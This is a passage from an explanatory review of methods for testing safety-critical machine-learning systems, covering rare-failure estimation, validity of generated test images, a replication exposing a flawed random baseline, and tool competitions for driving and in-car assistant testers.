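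Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated racing car that could hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that could fall over. They counted how many runs each method needed for its estimate to be within a factor of three of the reference value 95% of the time:

| System | Plain sampling | Importance sampling | Plain runs behind the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 11,000 | 750 | 5 million |
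| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 20 million |

The savings were about 14-fold and 34-fold. The researchers repeated the estimates many times and compared them with a large independent sample, so the results are good evidence that the proposal did not miss an important group of failures on either system.

The savings were larger when the goal was only to find a failure, because a search can stop at the first one, while an estimate needs samples from every common kind. In the typical case, the method found the humanoid's first failure with 3,100 times fewer runs than random testing. The speedup was smaller because the predictor had to be trained first. Random testing took 77 hours to find a failure, while the new method took six minutes plus 70 minutes of training, so it was 61 times faster overall.

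If the final version fails in different ways from the weaker ones, the predictor may underestimate the chance of failure from some starting conditions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that a limited number of runs will then often give too low an estimate. They suggest also running plain sampling and using its estimate if the sampling finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs.

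### Changing the traffic only at critical moments

The weight of a long drive is the product of the weights at each moment. If the proposal makes the manoeuvres at 100 successive moments twice as likely as in real traffic, the weight of the drive is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If it does so at only three moments, the weight is 1/8.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the vehicles around the car under test drive normally most of the time. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability that a neural network has learned. The network learns only from moments when a crash could be close, which removed 99.3% of the time steps from the training data in a related experiment. Its reward penalises crashes that carry large weights in the estimate, because a few of these can dominate the estimate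 and make it unreliable.

On a simulated two-lane motorway, 234 million tests in normal traffic gave a crash rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per 400 m drive. In the trained traffic, the car crashed in 0.32% of tests, about 20,000 times as often, and weighting the results gave an estimate close to the normal-traffic rate. The method needed 91,000 tests on average to reach the same precision as 190 million tests in normal traffic, about 2,100 times as many. The normal-traffic rate is based on only about 37 crashes, so its standard error is roughly 16%.

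Feng and colleagues also tried training the network on the traffic it was currently producing. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the resulting estimate was too low. They avoided this underestimate by collecting the training data with a fixed rule for choosing manoeuvres.

Evaluating a second driving system with the same trained traffic, unchanged, still took about 1,000 times fewer tests than in normal traffic. Engineers may therefore be able to train the traffic once and use it to test several systems.

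### Modelling the failure boundary

*Bayesian optimisation* uses a statistical model of earlier results to choose each test. Robert Moss and colleagues adapted it to estimating risk in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. Their method needs only pass-or-fail results. Its surrogate model is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts from nearby tests and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Each round adds three tests:

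1. *Exploration* tests a point where the model is very uncertain, at first favouring scenarios that are common in operation.
2. *Boundary refinement* tests a point where the predicted chance of failure is close to 50%.
3. *Failure sampling* draws a scenario from the predicted failure region, in proportion to its probability in operation.

After the last round, the method lays a fine grid over the space and computes

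$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\hat g(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)}$$

where $\hat g(x_i)$ is 1 if the model predicts a failure at grid point $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. The model can classify all 250,000 points of a 500 × 500 grid without running the system again. But the estimate then depends on the model being right about points that nobody has tested.

On three invented problems with known answers, the errors were below 1% after 999 tests. In another experiment, the researchers used only 90 tests on a problem with two separate failure regions and compared the three rules:

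| Rule | Share of tests that failed | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

Boundary refinement alone tended to concentrate on one region and neglect the other. Exploration alone found the fewest failures but was almost as accurate as all three rules together.

In the practical case, a runway detector, Moss and colleagues varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator. They assumed that angles follow a bell curve around 3° with a standard deviation of 0.5°, and that shorter distances are more common. From 999 tests, they estimated a failure probability of 0.58%, but they had no true value to compare it with. A random sample of about 17,000 images from the assumed distributions would have let them check the estimate with a relative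 error of 10%.

The experiment left out weather, time of day and other runways. Adding such variables makes the grid impractical, because with five variables the same spacing requires 31 trillion points. Moss and colleagues suggest other forms of importance sampling for such cases. (Moss is also a co-author of the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, with Mykel Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz and Anthony Corso.)

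When the risk changes from moment to moment, a tester can also make the proposal distribution depend on the current situation, as Innes and Ramamoorthy did with the distance between the cars. In the 2021 thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, Corso found such proposals more efficient than standard importance sampling, but noted that the number of possible situations may limit them.

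### Upper bounds

Importance sampling can badly underestimate the risk of a black-box system without warning, as *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) points out. An upper bound on the risk would protect engineers against this error, and Arief, Huang and colleagues developed a method for computing one in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020).

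The method first collects passing and failing runs, for example with the cross-entropy method or splitting, and trains a neural network to separate them. It then uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that a run falls in the region that the network classifies as failing. If this region contains every real failure, the estimate is an upper bound on the true failure probability, apart from sampling error. The bound is close to the true value if the network can describe the failure region accurately, and higher than necessary but still correct if the network is too simple.

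Passing runs alone can't prove that the region contains every failure. The tester also needs an assumption about the shape of the failure region, for example that a larger sensor error is never safer than a smaller one. In the sensor example, a single pass at 4.0 would then rule out all failures below 4.0 and give an upper bound of 31.7 in a million on the probability of failure. A pass at 4.7 would lower the bound to 1.3 in a million. But if the system also fails below −4, the assumption is false and both bounds are too low.

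### What a speed-up factor leaves out

A speed-up factor usually compares the runs needed for the final estimate and ignores those used to learn the proposal. Feng and colleagues' 2,100-fold speed-up, for example, does not include the runs used to train the traffic. This omission matters less if engineers can reuse a proposal for each new version of a system, but a new version may fail in new ways, and a proposal learned from an older one may miss them.

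A speed-up factor also doesn't show whether the assumed operating distribution is right. In the sensor example, if the standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability is 7.9 in a million, nearly eight times as high. Doing more runs to reduce the sampling error from 10% to 5% would be pointless if engineers can't tell whether the standard deviation is 1 or 1.1.

Innes and Ramamoorthy's crash probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ depends on a stronger assumption, that the time steps are independent given the car's position and the other listed features. In their example, if a detector misses 1% of images and a crash requires 20 misses in a row, the crash probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. But if low sun hid the car for a whole second in one drive in a million, the crash probability would be at least one in a million. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model leaves out weather and time of day.

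Comparing an estimate with a large plain sample does not test these assumptions, because both use the same model of traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues can use their 1.3 million reference runs to check whether the weighted estimate is right for their simulated motorway, but not to find out how often the car would be in danger on a real one. They also point out that recordings of human drivers do not show how people behave around an automated car.

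Engineers can check how much an estimate depends on the assumed distribution by replacing $p(x)$ in the weights with another plausible distribution and recalculating the estimate. This requires no new simulations, but it works only if the original proposal produced enough of the scenarios that matter under the new distribution.

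## Studies in which people judge the generated inputs

Most experiments on image models count a failure whenever the network's answer differs from the answer stored for the original image. Some of these failures are the tester's mistakes. If a tool brightens a road image until it is almost white, nobody can see the pedestrian in it, and the tester learns nothing about the detector from a miss. If the tool moves the pedestrian out of sight behind a parked car, the image is still a normal road scene, but "pedestrian" is no longer the right answer, and the experiment counts a detector that correctly reports no pedestrian as failing.

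Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input *valid* if people can confidently give it a label that belongs to the task. The almost white image is not valid by this definition. A valid input need not be realistic, since an altered photograph of a dog can look strange and still be recognisable. The image with the hidden pedestrian is valid, but it lacks *label preservation*.

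Invalid images and changed labels both reduce the number of reported failures that are real, and their effects multiply. Suppose a tool reports 1,000 failures, 80% of the images are valid, and half of the valid ones preserve the label. Only 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 400 are failures of the network. If another tool reports only 500 failures but both of its shares are 95%, it has found about 451 failures of the network, more than the first tool.

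### Three ways to make a test image

The simplest tools change pixels. DeepXplore brightens an image or covers parts of it, and DLFuzz adds faint noise that makes an error more likely. These tools typically go wrong when many small changes add up and make the image unrecognisable. The generated images also stay close to the originals, so large parts of the input space remain untested.

Other tools use a generative model, which learns to produce images from a short list of numbers. The space of all such lists is the model's *latent space*. One of these tools, Sinvad, adds a random amount to one number and generates an image from the new list. Small steps in this space can change the style, pose or colour of the whole picture, so the images are more varied. The typical fault of this approach is that a small step can also turn a 4 into a clear 9.

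A third group edits a model of the scene. DeepJanus, which searches for the boundary of correct behaviour, describes a handwritten digit as a set of curves, moves their control points and redraws the digit. The quality of the result depends on how well the model describes the original image. For photographs of house numbers, the same curves produce black-and-white outlines without the wall, the shadows or the neighbouring digits.

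### Five generators and 220 judges

Riccio and Tonella compared these four tools and a fifth, Feature Perturbations, which alters the early layers of a generative model. The tasks were classifying MNIST digits, house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN) and ImageNet photographs. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for each of the first two tasks. Each also produced 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which had no suitable scene model for it. The tools started from images of the digit 5 in the first two tasks and from images of pizza in the third.

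The images were judged by 220 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Two workers looked at each image and either named what it showed or said that it did not belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the two disagreed about validity. On average, people accepted 96% of the remaining digits and 81% of the remaining house numbers as valid. But only 38% of the valid house numbers, on average across the tools, still showed the original digit.

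The table compares Sinvad with DLFuzz. The last column follows from the published percentages:

| Images | Tool | Reported failures | Valid according to both judges | Valid with the label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| Digits | Sinvad | 100 | 96 | 56 |
| House numbers | DLFuzz | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| House numbers | Sinvad | 100 | 67 | 6 |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 20 | 20 | 19 |
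| ImageNet | Sinvad | 20 | 6 | 5 |

For house numbers, people confirmed only six of Sinvad's 100 failures. Most of the others that they could read no longer showed the original digit, so the classifier's answer did not match it. The judges disagreed on about a quarter of the house numbers from each tool, so a few more failures may be genuine. Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad does badly because it lets the generative model's internal values leave the range seen in training. Feature Perturbations keeps these values within that range, and all 20 of its pizza images were valid and still showed pizza.

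DLFuzz's images are the originals plus noise that a camera would rarely produce. Riccio and Tonella consider such changes more relevant to security than to ordinary operation, so DLFuzz's better score does not make it the better tool for safety testing. They suggest combining the approaches by creating new images with a generative model, filtering out the invalid ones, and using the rest as starting points for small pixel changes.

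### Validators that replace the judges

Paying two people to look at every image is impractical when a tool produces thousands, so researchers have built automated validators. Riccio and Tonella tested two, both of which use a *variational autoencoder*, a neural network whose encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and whose decoder rebuilds the image from that list. After training on the same images as the system under test, the network rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The validator rejects an image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original.

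The two validators set the limit differently. SelfOracle, which also looks for unusual camera images during simulated drives, uses only the training images. Riccio and Tonella set its limit to reject about one ordinary image in 10,000. DAIV also needs a collection of images that are certainly invalid, such as photographs of clothes for a digit classifier, and uses the limit that best separates the two collections.

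On average, the validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time. People accepted about 88% of the images, averaged in the same way, so a rule that accepted every image would have agreed with them more often than either validator did. The validators' rejections were mostly wrong. Among images on which the two judges agreed, the judges had rejected only 40 of the 256 that DAIV rejected and 29 of the 136 that SelfOracle rejected.

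For example, the judges recognised 75 of DeepXplore's digits and could not recognise 18. DAIV accepted all 18 unrecognisable images and rejected 65 of the 75 recognisable ones. The training digits all have a black background, so an image with a faint grey background differs from the autoencoder's training data, though people hardly notice the grey. Some of the unrecognisable images were almost completely black or white, which probably made them easy for the autoencoder to reconstruct.

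For ImageNet, the validators accepted every picture, including four from Sinvad that both judges rejected as showing no real object. ImageNet's photographs are so varied that the autoencoder learns edges, textures and colours from which it can rebuild almost anything. The four rejected pictures were patchworks of such features. DAIV also used celebrity portraits as its invalid collection, and these share so many features with ImageNet that no limit separated the two collections well. A validator for a pedestrian detector could have the same weakness, since street photographs are also varied.

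Neither validator checks label preservation. A clear 9 resembles the training images whether or not it began as a 4.

### Invalid images that raise coverage

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) introduced DAIV in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. They used it to check images that DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic had generated for eight classifiers of digits and house numbers. DAIV classified 42% of the images as invalid on average, and all of those from DeepConcolic.

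Dola and colleagues then measured coverage. In one digit classifier with 52 neurons, 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons and 100 invalid ones activated 35, so neuron coverage could not be used to tell the two sets apart. Adding the invalid images to the valid ones raised the number of activated neurons to 42, and coverage from 69.2% to 80.8%. As in the DeepGauge experiment, part of the rise may come from doubling the number of images. But across all classifiers, tools and coverage criteria, the invalid images reached at least as much coverage as the valid ones in 72% of cases, so rewarding coverage does not steer a search away from invalid images.

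The 42% depends heavily on the validator. Dola and colleagues also tested PixelCNN++, another kind of generative model, in place of the autoencoder. The autoencoder rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's images for three of the digit classifiers and under 1% for the fourth, while PixelCNN++ rejected all the images for all four. In Riccio and Tonella's study, which used one similar classifier and only the digit 5, people accepted all 99 of the DLFuzz digits on which they agreed. The 42% is therefore better understood as the share of images that one model rejected as unusual than as the share that people could not recognise.

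Dola and colleagues also added the autoencoder's estimate to DeepXplore's objective, so that the search favoured images resembling the training data. This produced 5.6 times as many valid digits and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers from the same starting images. However, they used the same autoencoder to guide the search and to assess whether the results were valid, and no people checked them.

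### Newer generative models

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used 364 human judges. They compared three kinds of generative model under the same evolutionary search: variational autoencoders, diffusion models, and *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), in which one network learns to make images that another cannot tell from real ones. Each search started from an image that the classifier got right and changed the image's latent numbers until the classifier's answer changed.

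For the larger of two step sizes, the table shows how many of the reported failures both judges considered valid with the label preserved:

| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
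| ImageNet pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

In total, people confirmed about a third of the failures (363 of 1,104). This share is lower than in the example of 1,000 failures because only 62% of the images were valid. About half of the valid images preserved the label. Images on which the judges disagreed count as unconfirmed in these totals, but Riccio and Tonella's percentages exclude them.

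Diffusion models were the best choice for colour photographs and the worst for digits and house numbers. Maryam and colleagues guided them with a text prompt that named the intended object, which may have helped to preserve labels. They report up to 32 times as many preserved labels as GANs on CIFAR-10, but their counts are 37 for diffusion models and 5 for GANs, a factor of about seven. Diffusion models also took one to two seconds per image, while the others took at most about 20 milliseconds. The difference adds up in a search that draws 25 images per round for up to 250 rounds.

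Larger steps found failures faster for teddy bears without making the images less valid. The researchers draw this conclusion generally, but it does not hold for house numbers from the diffusion model, where the larger step raised the number of reported failures from 66 to 95 while the number that people confirmed fell from 15 to 4.

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) used no human judges. Its tool, LATTE, encodes a starting image and an *anchor* image from another class as latent numbers, then moves the starting image's numbers three tenths of the way toward the anchor's. For example, a latent number that is 2 for the starting image and 8 for the anchor becomes 3.8. LATTE replaces the results with the closest entries in a learned list of typical values, which is meant to keep the image plausible, and then decodes them. It counts any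 change in the classifier's answer as a failure.

Duan and colleagues reported 2,982 failures for LATTE on one digit classifier, against 322 for Sinvad with the same budget. But because LATTE moves each image towards another class, some of the new images may belong to that class. Duan and colleagues describe a changed answer as a sign of instability, not a definite error. They used a separate vision network to measure how far each image had moved from its original. The average distance for digits was 0.112, compared with 0.135 for Sinvad, on a scale where identical images score 0. This is limited reassurance, because people in the earlier study found that only 58% of Sinvad's valid digits had kept their label, and because a change of a few pixels can turn one digit into another, as when a short stroke closes the top of a 4 and makes it a 9.

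### From digits to pedestrians

The human studies use small images and few objects that matter for safety. The digits measure 28 × 28 pixels and the house numbers 32 × 32, and the larger photographs show pizzas and teddy bears. Crowd workers can judge these as well as anyone, but an engineer testing a medical or aviation system might need a radiologist or a pilot to judge the images. For the ImageNet pictures, Riccio and Tonella gave the judges only four possible answers, including "pizza", which may have helped them recognise pizzas they would not have named unprompted.

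The proportion of false failures may also grow as systems improve. Riccio and Tonella cite their earlier study of DeepJanus, in which failing images were more often invalid when the classifier was good than when it was poor. A good classifier labels most recognisable images correctly, so the search has to distort them further before the classifier fails.

Recognisability is also an imperfect standard for judging images used to test a car. Low sun can hide a pedestrian from a human driver as well as from the camera. An image of that scene might be invalid by Riccio and Tonella's definition, but the car will meet such conditions and should slow down.

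### People's ratings of simulated drives

A driving scenario is valid if the situation could occur and the system could have avoided the failure. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to rate the safety of a simulated car from 1 to 5, which does not exactly measure validity. The participants watched the car in two simulators, BeamNG.tech and CARLA, on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset. They rated it on a road with obstacles and on one without. The test oracle recorded a failure if the car left its lane.

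People rated the passing drives as safer than the failing ones, so the oracle broadly matched their judgement. Obstacles made failing drives seem much less safe but had no significant effect on the ratings of passing ones. In CARLA, participants felt safer when they could control the car's speed (p = 0.013). The p-values are probably too small, because each person rated many drives and the test treats the ratings as independent.

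Birchler and colleagues also give examples of false passes, in which the oracle passed a dangerous drive. In one, the car ignored a speed bump and approached solid posts at 50 km/h, and in another it ran a red light. The car stayed in its lane in both drives.

Some of the details could also affect validity. The simulated speed bumps had sharp edges that damaged the car even at reasonable speeds, so a failure there could be caused by the simulator. One participant blamed a collision partly on the other car, which "was not behaving safely on the road". Participants made 14 negative and 11 positive comments about the placement, size and number of objects.

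The researchers did not ask whether each failure could happen on a real road or whether a careful driver could have prevented it. Testers have instead used formulas, such as safe-distance rules that exclude unavoidable collisions, but the results depend on an assumed reaction time. Experienced drivers could check those results by watching replays of the failing scenarios and answering both questions, much as the crowd workers did for digits.

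## Replications and tool competitions

Two teams can test the same methods on the same driving system and still disagree about which method is better. They may score efficiency differently, or one team may have given a method an advantage without noticing. Researchers can uncover such advantages by replicating the experiment. In a tool competition, the organisers run every tool themselves under the same rules.

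### How to score a method and compare it fairly

The simplest measure of efficiency is the number of failures that a method finds within its budget. Researchers also use the time to the first failure, the share of tests that fail, and the share of a list of requirements that the method violates at least once. To measure failure diversity, they group failing tests by similarity, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did with misclassified images, and count the groups that each method reaches. *Entropy* also takes into account how evenly the failures are spread:

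$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups and $p_j$ is the share of the method's failures in group $j$. The result is 0 if all the failures are in one group and 1 if every group has the same number.

Suppose that two methods each have three hours to test an emergency-braking system. The system must not hit a pedestrian, leave its lane or brake without reason. Method A chooses tests quickly and runs 400, while method B takes longer over each choice and runs 100. Their failures together form four groups, and the invented results are:

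| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 40 | 20 |
| Requirements violated | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Time to first failure | 50 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Share of tests that fail | 10% | 20% |
| Failures in each group | 38, 2, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 6, 6 |
| Groups reached | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Entropy | 0.14 | 0.79 |

Method A performs better than method B on the first two measures but worse on the others. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could report either method as better.

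A fair comparison gives both methods the same oracle and the same budget. It is usually better to measure the budget in hours than in number of tests, because hours include the time spent choosing each test, and they should also include training time. Lu, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *DeepQTest*, report that their reinforcement-learning tester needed 10.57 seconds on average to cause a realistic collision. But they had trained 12 models beforehand, and an engineer without a trained model would have to add the training time.

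Chance can also decide a single comparison, so researchers repeat each run and apply a significance test. The Mann–Whitney test, for example, ranks all the runs together to compute a p-value. A small p-value does not mean that the difference is large, so researchers also report an *effect size*. A common one is Vargha and Delaney's measure, which compares every run of method A with every run of method B:

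$$\hat A = \frac{\text{pairs that A wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Ten runs of each method give 100 pairs of runs. If method A wins 70 of them and ties 20, $\hat A$ is 0.80, and researchers usually call anything above 0.71 a large effect. $\hat A$ measures how often a method wins, not by how much. A method that finds 11 failures in every run scores 1.0 against one that always finds 10.

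### MORLOT and the random baseline

An experiment can meet most of these conditions and still reach the wrong conclusion. In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2023) presented MORLOT, a method that looks for violations of six requirements at once. They tested the driving system TransFuser in CARLA. The car had to keep to its lane, obey traffic rules, reach its destination in time, and avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, a pedestrian or a fixed object.

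At each step of the simulation, MORLOT chooses one of 17 actions. Most make a small change to the vehicle ahead, the pedestrian or the weather, such as slightly more throttle for the vehicle. For each requirement, MORLOT keeps a *Q-table*, which has a row for every situation it has met and an estimate of the future reward for every action. After taking action $a$ in situation $s$, receiving reward $r$ and reaching situation $s'$, it updates the estimate:

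$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the update, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of later rewards. For most requirements, the reward is one divided by the distance from a violation, or one million if the requirement is violated. MORLOT takes its next action from the table of whichever unviolated requirement had the highest reward at the last step. It starts with random actions and relies more on the tables as it learns. It does this learning within the test budget.

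Ul Haq and colleagues gave each method ten four-hour runs on each of three roads: a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. MORLOT violated more requirements than random testing on all three, with effect sizes of 0.91, 0.99 and 0.94 and p-values of about 0.001 or less. Two evolutionary methods did no better than random testing. Only MORLOT made the car hit the vehicle ahead, and the researchers concluded that only MORLOT could control that vehicle effectively.

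Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found a different explanation in the published program. A setting named "RL", on by default, made the program detect the random baseline's violations only from the calculated distances between objects, counting a collision when the distance reached zero. In most of the collisions that the simulator's sensors registered, the calculated distance came close to zero without reaching it, so the program did not count them for the baseline. The baseline received the sensors' collision reports only when the setting was off. This did not affect MORLOT, because the program set its distance to zero whenever a sensor registered a collision.

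Giamattei and colleagues ran MORLOT and both versions of the baseline 20 times on each road, which took 720 hours. The table shows the average number of violations per run:

| Road | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

When MORLOT and random testing used the same detection, the number of requirements they violated did not differ significantly on any road (p ≥ 0.86). Twenty runs are too few to rule out a small difference, but the results are hard to reconcile with effect sizes above 0.9. The version of random testing that used only distances matched the original baseline results, so the detection setting very probably produced MORLOT's apparent advantage. That version never recorded a collision with the vehicle ahead, whereas random testing with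 the sensors caused an average of 1.5, 9.2 and 0.45 per run on the three roads. Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun the evolutionary methods, so it is unclear whether the setting also affected those methods' results.

They also investigated why MORLOT had learned so little. An entry in a Q-table improves only when the tester returns to the same situation, and the program identified each situation by 19 continuous values. Even if each value had only ten levels, there would be 10¹⁹ situations. In four hours, MORLOT could run about 48 simulations of up to 2,500 steps each, or at most about 120,000 steps. The tables grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, which means MORLOT rarely encountered the same situation twice.

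The rule for choosing a requirement caused a second problem. After violating the easiest requirements, MORLOT used the rest of its budget trying to make the car hit a fixed object. Its reward for this was high because such objects were often fairly close, but the car did not hit one in any run of either study.

### The redesigned agent

Giamattei and colleagues then made three changes. They looked only for collisions with the vehicle ahead and stopped a simulation once the car overtook that vehicle. They also replaced the Q-table with a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates the reward of each action and can apply what it learns to similar situations. For comparison, they also ran the Q-table version with only the first two changes. This experiment took another 720 hours.

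The network caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road (p = 0.004) and the right turn (p = 0.003). The Q-table version did no better than random testing on any road, so the improvement came from replacing the table with a network, and narrowing the search to one requirement was not enough by itself. The researchers did not test a network with all six requirements, so the network might also have worked without the narrower goal.

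On the left turn, the network caused significantly fewer collisions than random testing (p = 0.002) because it learned to steer the vehicle ahead closer to the tested car, which earned a reward at every step but rarely led to a collision. On the other two roads, the same steering drove the vehicle ahead into roadside obstacles, leaving its tail in the lane, where the tested car hit it. Most of the network's collisions on these roads happened this way, so its doubled collision count does not show that it found twice as many kinds of failure.

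The random baseline was also weak. Only four of the 17 actions affected the vehicle ahead, and a small change to the left often cancelled an earlier one to the right. Giamattei and colleagues suggest that a learning tester should hold each action for several steps. If random testing did the same, it would produce larger manoeuvres and might reduce the network's lead.

### Competitions on virtual roads

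The workshop on search-based software testing, SBST, held its first competition for testers of self-driving cars in 2021. Five tools took part, and according to Group MMM's *Frenetic algorithm excels at SBST Competition!*, the Frenetic tool found the most diverse failures on average. The workshop later changed its name to SBFT. Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, describe the rules of the third competition:

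- Each tool designs roads as sequences of points, and a simulated car must follow them without leaving its lane.
- A road must not cross itself, have overly sharp turns or leave a map of 200 × 200 m.
- Each tool has three hours per run, including the time it takes to design the roads.
- A test fails if more than a set share of the car leaves the lane.

The two systems under test were BeamNG.AI, a conventional program that knows the whole road in advance, and Dave-2, a neural network that steers from camera images. BeamNG.AI drove at up to 70 km/h and failed when more than 85% of the car was outside the lane, while Dave-2 drove at up to 25 km/h and failed when more than 10% was. A single test usually took 30 to 40 seconds, according to *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024).

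The organisers scored the diversity of failures with a feature map of 10,000 cells, which divided two features of the road and two of the car's driving into ten intervals each. A tool's score was the number of cells it reached in a run, divided by the number that all the tools reached in all their runs. CRAG, which combines a systematic choice of road layouts with a search for exact shapes, won with a total of 0.222 for the two systems. RIGAA came second with 0.151, and the other four tools scored 0.070 or less. CRAG also found the most failures.

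They did not in 2024. Biagiola and Klikovits (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, used the same systems and time limit but based only half of the diversity score on the feature map. The other half came in equal parts from the share of failure groups reached and from entropy. Three tools took part, with six runs on each system:

| Tool | BeamNG.AI: failures per run | BeamNG.AI: diversity | Dave-2: failures per run | Dave-2: diversity | Final score |
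|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 41.2 | 0.29 | 16.8 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| OptAngle | 167.2 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

OptAngle found four times as many failures of BeamNG.AI as CRAG did but came last on diversity. In the tests of Dave-2, the diversity scores partly reflect the number of failures, since a tool that finds two or three failures in a run can cover at most two or three groups.

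The 2023 and 2024 reports give no results for a random generator, so they show which entrant did best but not whether any entrant did better than random testing. The three hours also did not include the time AmbieGenVAE's developers had already spent training the neural network it uses to search.

The number of entrants fell from six to three, which Biagiola and Klikovits attribute to a similar competition for drones at the same workshop. Later competitions for cars set a different task. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools and a baseline at selecting tests from an existing collection. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues, 2026) also covered regression testing, which means retesting a system after a change.

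Control engineers have a competition, ARCH-COMP, for tools that search for violations of requirements written in temporal logic. In *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*, Menghi, Arcaini and colleagues (2023) describe it as a friendly competition and compare the tools on a shared set of benchmark models. Temporal logic formulas define precisely what counts as a failure, which makes it easier to give every tool the same oracle.

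### A competition with a random baseline

*DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) included a random generator. The tools tested assistants that use a language model to answer drivers' questions from the car's manual. An assistant failed if it left out a relevant safety warning, for example about using adaptive cruise control in bad weather. The organisers used an open-source assistant and one from BMW, each with two manuals and two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-Chat. Each tool had six two-hour runs on each of these eight combinations.

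Questions had to be in English, contain fewer than 25 words, and not be nearly identical to earlier ones. The oracle was also a language model. On 1,000 answers that people had checked, its F1 score was 0.824. F1 accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect oracle would score 1.

A tool's final score was the average of three shares: the manual's warnings that it got the assistant to omit, the questions that failed, and the groups of failures that it reached. The random generator asked a language model to write questions about randomly chosen warnings. Averaging the published results for the eight combinations gives:

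| Tool | Warnings omitted | Questions that failed | Groups reached | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 54% | 43% | 84% | 0.59 |
| Exida | 36% | 57% | 79% | 0.57 |
| Warnless | 42% | 43% | 81% | 0.55 |
| Random | 41% | 28% | 85% | 0.51 |
| CRISP | 38% | 28% | 67% | 0.44 |

ATLAS won by favouring warnings it had not yet explored and by adding filler words such as "um" to its questions. Three of the four tools beat random testing overall, mainly because more of their questions failed. But the random generator reached the most groups on average, and its questions led the assistants to omit more of the manuals' warnings than Exida's did. CRISP found the most failures, 898, yet finished behind the random generator. The organisers published no significance tests for the ranking, and oracle errors could affect a lead as small as ATLAS's 0.02 over Exida.

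A tool's score for groups also depends on which other tools enter, because the organisers form the groups from all the entrants' failures together. Suppose that tools X and Y each get an assistant to omit 50% of the warnings. X's questions fail 30% of the time and reach six of eight groups, while Y's fail 50% of the time and reach four. X leads overall by 0.52 to 0.50. If a new entrant then finds failures in eight other groups, X reaches six of 16 groups and Y four of 16, so Y leads by 0.42 to 0.39, although neither tool has run another test.

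### When rankings carry over

A change in the system under test can also reverse a ranking. On BMW's assistant with GPT-5-Chat, CRISP came first with one manual (0.51) and last with the other (0.41). Its score was lower only because the share of groups it reached fell from 91% to 60%. It got the assistant to omit 26% of the warnings with each manual, and the share of failing questions rose from 35% to 38%.

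For the road competitions, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, examined which roads cause failures. They used 6,122 roads from Frenetic and two other competition tools, half of which had made the simulator's own driving program leave its lane. Their method, *instance-space analysis*, has four steps:

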